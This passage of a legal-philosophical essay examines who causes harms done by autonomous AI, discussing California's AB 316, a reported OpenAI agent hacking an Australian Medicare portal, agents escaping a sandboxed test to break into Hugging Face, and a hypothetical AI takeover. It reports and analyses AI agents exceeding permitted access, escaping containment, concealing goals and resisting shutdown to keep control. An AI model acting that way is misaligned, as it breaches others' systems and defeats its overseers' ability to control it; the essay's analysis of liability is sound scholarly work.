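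In Hart and Honoré's terms, the statute roughly stops a defendant from comparing its AI to B, who chose to pour petrol on the flames. The defendant can still compare it to the tree that fell on the bruised man, because that comparison depends on how unexpected the event was. The two arguments may be hard to separate. If a developer says its system acted so independently that nobody could have foreseen the result, a judge would have to decide whether this is permitted evidence about foreseeability or the forbidden defence in different words.

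The statute also concerns only the AI's autonomy, not the choices of the people who use it. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell said in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by her office, that AI had already "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". In such a case the child makes the last choice, and a company could still argue that this choice broke the chain of causation. That argument would be hard to win if the court shared Lord Bingham's view that the young and the vulnerable are exceptions.

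### The Medicare portal

A chatbot that gives bad advice is much like a web page with a mistake on it. That comparison is harder to apply to the agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patients' records.

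OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack unacceptable. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

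According to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". OpenAI was denying that it meant to hack anything, but it did not claim that the agent alone was responsible. It also apologised and said it should have responded better.

People outside the company described the agent in different ways. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* said the model had hacked the system "of its own volition", although the title implies that the model had no intentions. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT's School of Computing Technologies, thought it disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. He said an AI company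 could prevent such hacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

McKay's point makes it harder to call the agent independent. The agent tried another route when the first one failed, which is some evidence that it controlled what it was doing. But it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it. It was more like the AI in the bank experiments that chose hacking as a way to make money for a user than the AI that wanted influence for itself. The agent also may not have understood that it was entering a real government system without permission, in which case its act was not informed.

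OpenAI had also run the agent without the usual safeguards, much as Jeffrey turned off the burglar alarm before leaving the entrance unwatched. So OpenAI probably remained a cause of the breach even on Hart and Honoré's principles. The Australian government did not have to reject those principles to hold the company responsible.

The government's media release said that "a rogue AI agent" had infiltrated its websites, but ministers directed their complaints at OpenAI, calling the disclosure inadequate. They set up a review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach.

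Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age why a prosecution would be difficult. One possible offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires proof of intention or knowledge. In Hattie's view, an AI agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would therefore have to attribute the intention or knowledge to the company or a person, even though the agent may have done something that nobody directed or foresaw. If the prosecutor failed, nobody could be convicted of that offence, even if the break-in looked deliberate.

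The review recommended that officials consider changing this. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison to a gun suggests that a company does harm through its AI, as Massee did with the prop gun. The proposed offence instead suggests that the model does the harm and the company fails to stop it.

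After June, developers had less reason to be surprised by such incidents. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be in a test environment without internet access found a way online and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the agents had a test to solve and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the Hugging Face hack was predictable and titled her article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner 2026). Each incident makes the foreseen-risk exception easier to apply to the next one.

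The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* reported that August that no settled rule made the developers liable, and that it was unclear whether "the AI did it" could be a defence. But AB 316 had already ruled out that defence in the civil cases it covers. Victims in California might still have trouble proving that a developer was negligent, but the developer could not win by blaming the AI's autonomy.

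### Unpredictability as an excuse

Legal scholars had been discussing such a defence for years. In 2017 Kowert reported a suggestion that an unpredictable AI could count as a superseding cause, which would relieve its makers of liability. Being unpredictable is different from choosing freely, since a storm can be unpredictable without choosing anything, and a person can choose freely even when everybody knows what they will do. A defence based on unpredictability compares the AI to the falling tree, and requires the developer to show that it had no reason to expect what happened.

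*Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, separates two problems that AI raises for the rules on causation. One is that people may be unable to prove what happened inside an opaque system. The other is that if an autonomous AI can count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using one.

Suppose a warehouse company replaces a human forklift driver with an AI. If the human driver carelessly ran somebody over, the company would have to pay, even if the driver alone had caused the accident. If the AI did the same and counted as an intervening agent, the victim might get nothing. The company would not have caused the accident, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness might not cover a machine, and the machine has no money. The company would then have a reason to replace careful drivers with a less careful AI.

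This is a good reason to deny companies the defence, but it doesn't show that the AI is not an intervening agent, because a conclusion about who caused an accident can be true even if it gives companies bad incentives. The chapter discusses whether AI sometimes justifies departing from the ordinary principles of causation. A court would need to depart from them only if they gave the wrong result, so taking this option seriously means accepting that the ordinary principles might excuse some people who use AI.

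Abungu better explains why developers in particular should be responsible. The article is about American negligence law and personal injuries that AI agents cause with little or no human supervision. A developer may say it could not have foreseen an injury because its system is opaque and unpredictable. Abungu replies that these properties result from the developer's own "abstraction choices", because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems people can interpret and predict. It would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse.

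A developer might object that nobody knows how to build an equally capable but predictable system. If so, it did not choose unpredictability over a similar alternative. But it still chose to build and release the system, when it could have waited or settled for a less capable one. Abungu's argument therefore helps address the awkward result that a developer seems to have a better excuse the less it understands its system, because ignorance is a poor excuse if the developer deliberately went ahead without understanding the danger.

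Much then depends on how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm. Abungu thinks courts should treat physical injury from misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable in general, so a plaintiff would not have to show that anyone could have predicted how a particular stove would come on. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would similarly hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, and that Maarten Herbosch would ask whether they could have foreseen the category of harm. But Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues say it is unclear how courts will decide these questions, so two judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

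Abungu's main reform concerns whether developers owe a duty of care. Abungu would leave proximate cause to judges, who would keep liability from extending too far by examining the facts of each case closely. The argument therefore does not rule out that an AI's free choice could displace its developer as the cause. But it could help establish the duty that the foreseen-risk exception requires. If a developer has a duty to guard against misalignment and a misaligned system kills somebody, the death is the kind of harm the developer had to prevent, even if the system chose to kill.

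In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI's behaviour as evidence about the humans behind it. They worry that the AI's autonomy shields those humans from liability. In their example, a user asks a system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they have no legal standing. The user asked for something innocent, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

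Mukherjee and Chang would have courts treat such a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then map how the developer, the user and everyone else involved contributed to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not think that AI is conscious or culpable. On their approach, an AI's planning and persistence can be evidence about human fault, while on Hart and Honoré's they could help to show that the AI had replaced humans as the cause of the harm.

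The third proxy seems more reliable than the first. Weak safeguards are good evidence that a developer was careless, but an AI's goals may be poor evidence of what its developer wanted. A court that inferred from the Medicare agent's persistence that OpenAI wanted to hack the Australian government would probably be wrong. Such an inference would be even less reliable if the AI had developed a goal its developer had tried to prevent.

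### A view about causation, or a way to make somebody answer?

The supporters of AB 316 gave both kinds of reason. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill preserved the principle that humans are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous their "tools" are. This sounds like a claim about causation, because a tool is not an agent whose choice could break the causal link between the humans and the harm. But Krell also wanted the bill to ensure "that there is a legal entity held to account", and a legislature could want that regardless of who caused the harm.

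People who think the bill expresses a view about causation can point out that plaintiffs still have to prove causation. If an AI's autonomy meant that its developer had not caused the harm, plaintiffs should fail at that stage, and barring the defence would achieve very little. The legislators therefore seem to have assumed that a developer can cause harm through an autonomous system. One group that supported the bill called the argument from a product's autonomy "specious", which suggests that its members thought the argument was false, not just harmful. No such defence had succeeded before 2025, which also fits the view that the legislature was confirming what courts would have decided anyway.

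However, a legislature can bar a defence without denying the facts behind it. Ignorance of the law is generally no defence, but that rule doesn't imply that everyone knows the law. AB 316 likewise bars the defence that an AI autonomously caused the harm, without declaring that this never happens. Plaintiffs must still prove causation, but if they only have to show that the developer made a factual contribution and that the harm was foreseeable, the legislature hasn't had to decide whose deed the harm was. A causal minimalist could then accept the whole statute.

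Most of the supporters' reasons are also about consequences. They wanted companies to test their products carefully, victims to have somebody to sue, and those who profit from AI to bear its risks. The committee quoted an article by Michael Duffy, who thought it necessary "in the present state of things" to avoid ideas that would let the creators of AI escape liability. That qualification makes sense for a policy, which lawmakers may need to change later, but it would be strange to attach it to a claim that a certain kind of choice does not cause deaths.

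Australia's proposed offence fits the policy reading even better. It relies on Honoré's distinction between failing to prevent a harm and causing it, and would let a court convict a company while attributing the harmful conduct to the model. Burke's remark about a loaded computer shows that a minister can support such a law and still think of the AI as a weapon, so the wording of the offence doesn't prove what the government believes about causation.

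On balance, policy explains more of what these institutions did. *Moffatt* is the main exception, because the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own information. That makes sense for a chatbot on a company's website, but it would be much harder to treat everything an agent did after escaping a test environment as the developer's own act.

Lawyers also often rely on AI having no legal personality, and Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting it. The lack of legal personality explains why a victim cannot sue an AI, but it is a poor reason to deny that an AI could be an intervening agent. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons and whose masters could be liable for their business dealings. Slaves could act freely, deliberately and knowingly in at least some of those dealings, and their masters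 were not made liable because slaves were incapable of choice.

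## An AI takeover worked through

Suppose the head of an AI company signs public warnings that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. The company trains a new system, which in tests sometimes resists shutdown and hides what it is doing. Further training makes this rarer but does not stop it. The company releases the system anyway because its competitors are about to release theirs. Eight months later, the system takes control of the data centres it runs on and of enough robots and factories to keep them going. It has come to want control over its own future, a goal that nobody gave it, and it expects people to try to take that control away. It makes a pathogen in an automated laboratory and releases it, killing everybody within a month.

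No human helped the system and no outsider hijacked it, so the later choice that matters is the AI's own. A short argument suggests that this choice could not break the chain of causation, whatever kind of thing the AI is:

1. The AI's decision to kill either was the free, deliberate and informed act of a responsible agent, or it was not.
2. If it was not, it could not break the chain.
3. If it was, it was the very kind of act that the developer had a duty to guard against.
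4. A voluntary intervention does not break the chain when it is the very kind of act that the earlier agent had a duty to guard against.
5. So the AI's decision did not break the chain, and the humans who built and released the system caused the extinction.

If the argument works, nobody has to settle whether an AI can be a responsible agent before deciding who caused the extinction.

### If the AI is not a responsible agent

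The first premise is hard to deny. An AI might be partly responsible, as a fourteen-year-old is, but an act that falls even slightly short of the standard is not a voluntary intervention. There might also be no decision to kill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively giving it up. If people gave up control little by little and died as a result, there might be no single act of the AI's that could relieve them of responsibility.

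The second premise needs an addition, because the tree that fell on the bruised man broke the causal chain without being an agent. An AI that is not a responsible agent could also break the chain if what it did was extraordinary and the developer did not foresee it. In an example from Hart and Honoré that Lipton quotes, someone lights a fire, knowing from a reliable forecast that a hurricane will arrive within the hour. The hurricane spreads the fire, but the person who lit it still caused the damage, however abnormal the hurricane is. A developer that had warned of a takeover would be in a similar position, although its forecast would be much less certain.

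The developer is also more closely connected to the danger than the person who lit the fire, who did not make the hurricane. If the system already had its dangerous goal when the company released it, that goal was an existing condition, so it could not displace the developer as the cause. So the second premise is probably true in this scenario. But foresight now matters on both sides of the argument, because it helps to stop an AI that is not an agent from counting as a coincidence and to show that an AI that is an agent did what the developer should have guarded against.

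### What developers foresaw

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By itself, the statement is weak evidence that these signatories foresaw a takeover, because it would also cover the risk of extinction from terrorists who used AI to design a weapon.

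Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They explain that a system with the wrong goals might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the report's reviewers.

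In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for investors that described risks very close to the scenario above. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that misalignment or self-preserving behaviour could lead increasingly autonomous systems to act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention. It added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives.

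Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot complain later, so a company could include extinction without taking it seriously. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility of losing key staff. But Amodei has also raised such risks outside the prospectus. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and he warned in September that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

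Altman is less willing to give numbers, and says in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) that he does not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate of 10%. But a developer can foresee a danger without a number, just as the guard who leaves a smallpox laboratory open can foresee a theft without knowing the odds.

The numbers would matter under Lord Reid's test in *Dorset Yacht*, which depends on whether the later act was very likely. Even a 25% chance is not "very likely", and Amodei's figure presumably covers all AI, so the chance that any one release would cause extinction should be lower. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, by contrast, a small chance of everybody dying could easily make a release negligent.

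The exception depends on what a careful developer would have foreseen, whether or not this developer announced the risk. Once an international report had described loss of control, a competitor that had said nothing would have had no better excuse than the company that signed the warnings.

### A general warning and a particular act

The developer could still argue that it had foreseen "loss of control" but not a pathogen from an automated laboratory. Courts do not usually require such specific foresight. In *Empress Car* nobody had to predict which vandal would open the tap, and in *Maybin* it was enough that people could foresee the general nature of the later act.

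*Watson*, the case about the derailed tank car, is more helpful to the developer. The court distinguished a careless smoker from an arsonist, even if both would have lit the same vapour with the same kind of match. But developers warned of AI systems that would deceive people and resist control in pursuit of their own goals, so deliberate harm by an AI was the danger they expected. If they had warned only that AI might malfunction, say by giving patients the wrong dose of a drug, a deliberate massacre might be as different from the expected danger as arson was from carelessness.

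A warning like "something may go wrong with AI" covers every possible accident, so it would be unfair to use it as evidence that somebody foresaw this one. A reasonable standard is whether a careful developer could work out from the warning what precautions to take. A warning about loss of control meets that standard, because a developer could test whether a system resists shutdown, limit what it can access, and delay its release if the tests go badly. In the scenario, the company ran these tests and they went badly, so it had a much more specific warning than any statement it had signed.

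### Who had a right to the developer's care?

Under the third premise, the developer also had a duty. According to Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law may give someone a duty to prevent harm because of their status, because they undertook to prevent it, or because they caused the peril. While a parent has a duty to their child because of their status, a developer that makes a dangerous system has one because it caused the peril.

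It may also have one for the second. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman say the company's core belief is that AI should ensure people stay in control. If governments held back in reliance on such statements, the developer would be a little like the false friend who promises to rescue a weak swimmer. The comparison is imperfect because stating a belief isn't making a promise, but the argument from peril doesn't require a promise.

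The developer owed this duty to everybody its system might kill, not just to its customers. Unlike Bosque, who chose to inject the heroin Kennedy supplied, almost none of the people who died in the takeover had chosen to take the risk, though a few of the developer's own employees might have. A duty to the people alive at the time is enough for the exception, so it does not matter here whether anyone can also have duties to generations who would otherwise have been born.

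A harder problem is whether the developer breached its duty. Lord Reid thought that the authorities could run an open Borstal, knowing that trainees would escape and commit crimes, if they had carefully weighed this against the benefits. A developer could similarly argue that AI helps people find treatments for diseases, and that if the most cautious company stops, a less cautious one may take its place. Bengio and colleagues report that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind. If the release was justified, there was no breach, and the exception would not apply. Hart and Honoré would then treat a freely choosing AI as the cause of the extinction, even though the developer foresaw it.

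This defence seems weak in the scenario. The Borstal authorities had public power to decide how to reform young offenders, and they mostly put the neighbours' property at risk. Nobody gave the developer power to risk everyone's lives. The developer may also have undermined its own case. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that both companies called for a global slowdown in June 2026 and released new flagship models in the same fortnight. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since a country can want general disarmament and still refuse to disarm alone. But a company that thinks everyone is moving too fast can't easily say that its own release was safe, so it has to argue that holding back by itself would have achieved nothing.

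### Causing or only occasioning

The fourth premise is the foreseen-risk exception. Courts apply it, but Honoré's work suggests a reading on which the decorator who left the door unlocked only provided the opportunity for the theft, and the thief caused the loss. If that is right, the argument fails for an AI that was a responsible agent, because its developer would have to answer for the extinction without having caused it.

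Holding the developer legally liable wouldn't settle whether it caused the deaths. Gardner's draft for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law sometimes holds people responsible for what their animals or machines do, whether or not they contributed to it themselves. A court could hold the developer responsible on the same basis.

A defender of the argument could instead use Lipton's standard, on which a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect. The release did that, especially given what the developer foresaw, so it was *a* cause of the extinction even if the AI chose freely. And as Gardner's example of the coerced gunman shows, one agent's contribution needn't shrink because another's grows. This fits the bank experiments, where participants gave both the developer and the AI high causation ratings.

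That saves the conclusion only by weakening it. If Lipton is right, humans were a cause of the extinction whether or not the AI was a responsible agent. But the stronger claim, that humans and not the AI killed everyone, follows only if the AI was not a responsible agent. So the dispute about AI agency still matters, though less to whether the developer has something to answer for than to whether anyone else does.

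### Changing the facts

The theories differ more clearly on other versions of the story. In the table, the release counts as unjustified except where nobody could have foreseen the danger.

| What changes | Hart and Honoré | Harm-within-the-risk test | Causal minimalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | If the AI is not a responsible agent, the developer caused the deaths; if it is, the developer caused or occasioned them | Developer responsible | Developer contributed |
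| Nobody could have foreseen the danger | If the AI is a responsible agent, it alone caused the deaths; if not, the developer may have | Developer not responsible | Developer contributed |
| The AI acts centuries later | As in the original story, unless something else displaced the developer in the meantime | Developer responsible | Developer contributed |
| Later AIs supplied the goals | The developer caused the deaths if no AI involved is a responsible agent; if one is, the answer depends on whether the developer's duty covered later AIs | Developer responsible if the risk included later AIs | Developer contributed |
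| The AI is a full moral agent | The AI caused the deaths, and the developer caused or occasioned them | Developer responsible, unless the risk covered only malfunctions | Developer contributed |

Minimalists give the same answer in every version because the release was always a but-for condition. They can still think some of these developers are much worse than others, but they have to explain why without appealing to causation.

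Hart and Honoré might call the developer the cause even when nobody could have foreseen the danger, again because conditions that already exist when someone acts, even unknown ones, do not displace the act as the cause. So if a developer released a system that was not a responsible agent but already had a hidden goal that would lead it to kill, the release might be the cause of the killing. The developer would still be blameless, like Michael Massee with the prop gun. If an extraordinary event gave the system that goal after its release, the event would probably displace the developer as the cause.

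Delay alone does not seem to break causal responsibility. English judges once had a rule that a killer was not legally the cause of a death that came more than a year and a day after the act. Moore's entry treats this as a rule of policy, and it is hard to see it as anything else. If somebody buries a bomb and it explodes decades later, the explosion seems no less that person's doing because of the delay. A system that had its plan from the start and hid it for three centuries would be similar to the bomb.

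But if the system spent those centuries talking to people, changing its mind and responding to new laws, the release begins to look as remote a cause as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. Moore complains that Hart and Honoré can explain why causation breaks suddenly but not why it fades gradually. The harm-within-the-risk test can't explain this fading either, since it compares the harm with the risk and ignores how long the harm took to arrive.

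AI systems might also shape each other's goals. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that its models write much of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future ones. If such a model accidentally passed on a dangerous goal, that would be one more step in a process the developer had started. If the model was a responsible agent and passed on the goal deliberately, it would resemble Diana, the goddess who designed Ernie. The developer would then be causally responsible for the takeover only if it had a duty to guard against both the first AI's choice and its successor's. The prospectus suggests that the first AI's choice was foreseeable too.

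In the last version, the AI has feelings and understands moral reasons as well as any adult. It meets both List's and Véliz's conditions, and the extinction looks most like murder. A developer that found signs of danger in its tests would still have had good reason for caution before it brought the new agent into the world with so much power. The developer might reply that it had no right to restrain such a being merely because the AI might do something terrible, since people don't lock up ordinary adults on that ground. But the Borstal trainees were people too, and the officers still had to watch them.

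### People who objected and people who never knew

Even if the developer did cause the extinction, its staff would be a tiny fraction of humanity, and some of them might have tried to stop it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Such a person might have contributed to the fatal system through earlier work. Resigning does not undo that contribution, but it would be odd to call the extinction this person's deed.

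Customers also contributed, because their money and attention helped companies to build more AI systems. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Hart and Honoré would probably treat an ordinary subscription as a normal condition of what happened, like the oxygen in a forest fire. A single subscription is also unlikely to have made any difference, and billions of people did not contribute even that. A baby who died in the takeover had done nothing to bring it about, so "humanity caused its own extinction" cannot mean that every human did.

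### Governments that failed to act

Governments are better placed to represent humanity, and in the scenario they failed to stop the release. Hart and Honoré allow that a failure to act can be a cause. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, recalls their example of flowers that die from lack of water. If a gardener had agreed to look after the flowers, "lack of water" is an unsatisfying explanation, because we want to know why the gardener didn't water them. The famine that officials blamed on a lack of food reserves is similar.

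It was reasonable to expect something from governments by 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. In September, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that "governments must now step in", whether the fears were justified or just marketing. Governments have a partial excuse, though it gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they understand a risk may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence, it may come too late.

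Moore would deny that governments caused anything by doing nothing, because he thinks an omission is literally nothing and so cannot have effects. Stark replies with an example based on the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's work. When a man dies from a shot through the heart, his brain dies because oxygenated blood fails to reach it. If no absence could be part of a causal process, the person who shot him would not have caused his death. The example shows that some absences matter to causation, but Stark accepts that it doesn't show that all omissions are causes. A government's failure to act might therefore still be a reason to hold it responsible without being a cause.

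Two governments that could have prevented the disaster together might also both escape responsibility for it. Suppose that humanity would have survived only if the United States and China had both restrained their developers, and neither did. Each can say that its own restraint would have been useless without the other's. According to Moore's entry, courts treat this kind of excuse differently for acts and omissions. If two people start fires that are each enough to burn down a house, courts hold both liable, but if two people fail to act and each failure is enough for the harm, courts mostly hold neither liable.

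Simester thinks an omission can be a cause but can never relieve an earlier agent of causal responsibility, because "one cannot break causal chains by failing to break them", as Stark quotes him. On this view, if a regulator should have stopped a release but did not, both the regulator and the developer are causes of the takeover.

Stark is less sure. In his example, one man slashes another with a knife and the wound becomes infected. The doctor on duty, the victim's sworn enemy, refuses to treat him, and the victim dies, although antibiotics would have saved him. Simester's view implies that the attacker and the doctor both caused the death. Stark suggests that the law could accept this and still treat the fairness of holding the attacker responsible for the death as a separate question, as German criminal theory does. An omission might then relieve the attacker of that responsibility if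 it breached a duty and was either unforeseeable or a free, deliberate and informed choice not to help.

Even Stark's approach would rarely help a developer. He contrasts the hostile doctor with one who forgets to give a poisoned patient the antidote, and says this forgetfulness is too foreseeable to relieve the poisoner of responsibility. Governments are often slow and distracted, so a developer that released a dangerous system while they were still arguing about it could hardly claim that their failure to stop it was a surprise. The developer would have a stronger argument if a government had understood the danger, had a duty to stop the release, and deliberately let it go ahead because it wanted humanity to die out.

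Simester's rule preserves an existing causal connection but cannot create one. If the AI's free choice had already broken the connection between the developer and the deaths, a government's failure to switch the AI off would not restore it.

### Could humanity be the one who did it?

If no government and no individual acted for humanity, perhaps humanity acted as a group. Gardner discusses a related suggestion about the two hunters who independently shoot a third, which is to treat the two shots as a single joint cause and so avoid saying that neither caused the death. Gardner objects that the hunters did nothing together, and that philosophers cannot pretend they did in order to save a theory. Developers in a race are not strangers, but they are even less like partners, since each releases its system partly to beat the others.

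List and Pettit's work on corporations suggests what humanity would need for an AI release to count as its own act. A company can act because it has goals, a way of making decisions and people with authority to carry them out. A decision can be the company's even if its receptionist knows nothing about it. Humanity would similarly need a procedure for deciding whether to allow such systems and enough control over developers to enforce the decision, and the developer would have to act under that decision. None of this happens in the scenario. If a treaty among nearly all states had permitted the release, it would be much easier to say that humanity had taken the gamble and lost, although many people would have voted against it.

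This has the awkward consequence that humanity would be more responsible for its extinction if it were better organised. But states that could have made a treaty and chose not to can be responsible for leaving humanity without any way to decide collectively. That responsibility belongs to those states and their leaders, not to the people who had no influence over them.

We also speak more loosely when we say that humanity went to the Moon, although only twelve people walked on it, and we don't mean that everyone else helped. In that sense, humanity built the AI, and if the developer caused the extinction, then humanity did too. This looser sense is enough to distinguish an AI takeover from an asteroid strike, but not to accuse humanity of hubris, as Riedener does when he writes about humanity driving itself extinct. The accusation would apply to billions of people because of what a few thousand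 did.

### What "self-inflicted" adds

An injury can be self-inflicted without being intentional. A man who shoots himself in the foot while cleaning his gun has a self-inflicted wound. So the extinction could still be self-inflicted even though the developer meant well, but it would not be suicide.

A harm is self-inflicted only if whoever does it also suffers it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the foreseen-risk exception. The exception applies because the developer had a duty to other people, so it depends on the wrongdoer and the victims being different. To call the extinction self-inflicted, we have to treat both as humanity. We could say that humanity as a group has duties to its members, as a company has duties to its employees. But then the wrong is something the group did to its members, and it is less clear that anybody did it to themselves.

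The phrase may also invite a longer view than the law takes. Honoré observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that lawyers look at the harm done by particular actions, while historians may assess an agent's conduct over a whole lifetime. A historian of the takeover would start well before the release. Bengio and colleagues trace worries about loss of control back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, so people had been discussing the danger since the early days of computing. Even if the AI's choice broke the chain of causation, this history could show that the institutions that ignored the danger lacked prudence, which is what interests Sandberg.

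Imprudence still differs from inflicting harm on oneself. If a man keeps a tiger in his house against everyone's advice and it kills him, he has caused his own death on Hart and Honoré's principles, because a tiger is not a responsible agent and the danger was obvious. But the tiger inflicted the wounds, and no doctor would record them as self-inflicted. Most people who died in an AI takeover would be more like the man's neighbours, some of whom had complained about the tiger and some of whom had never heard of it.
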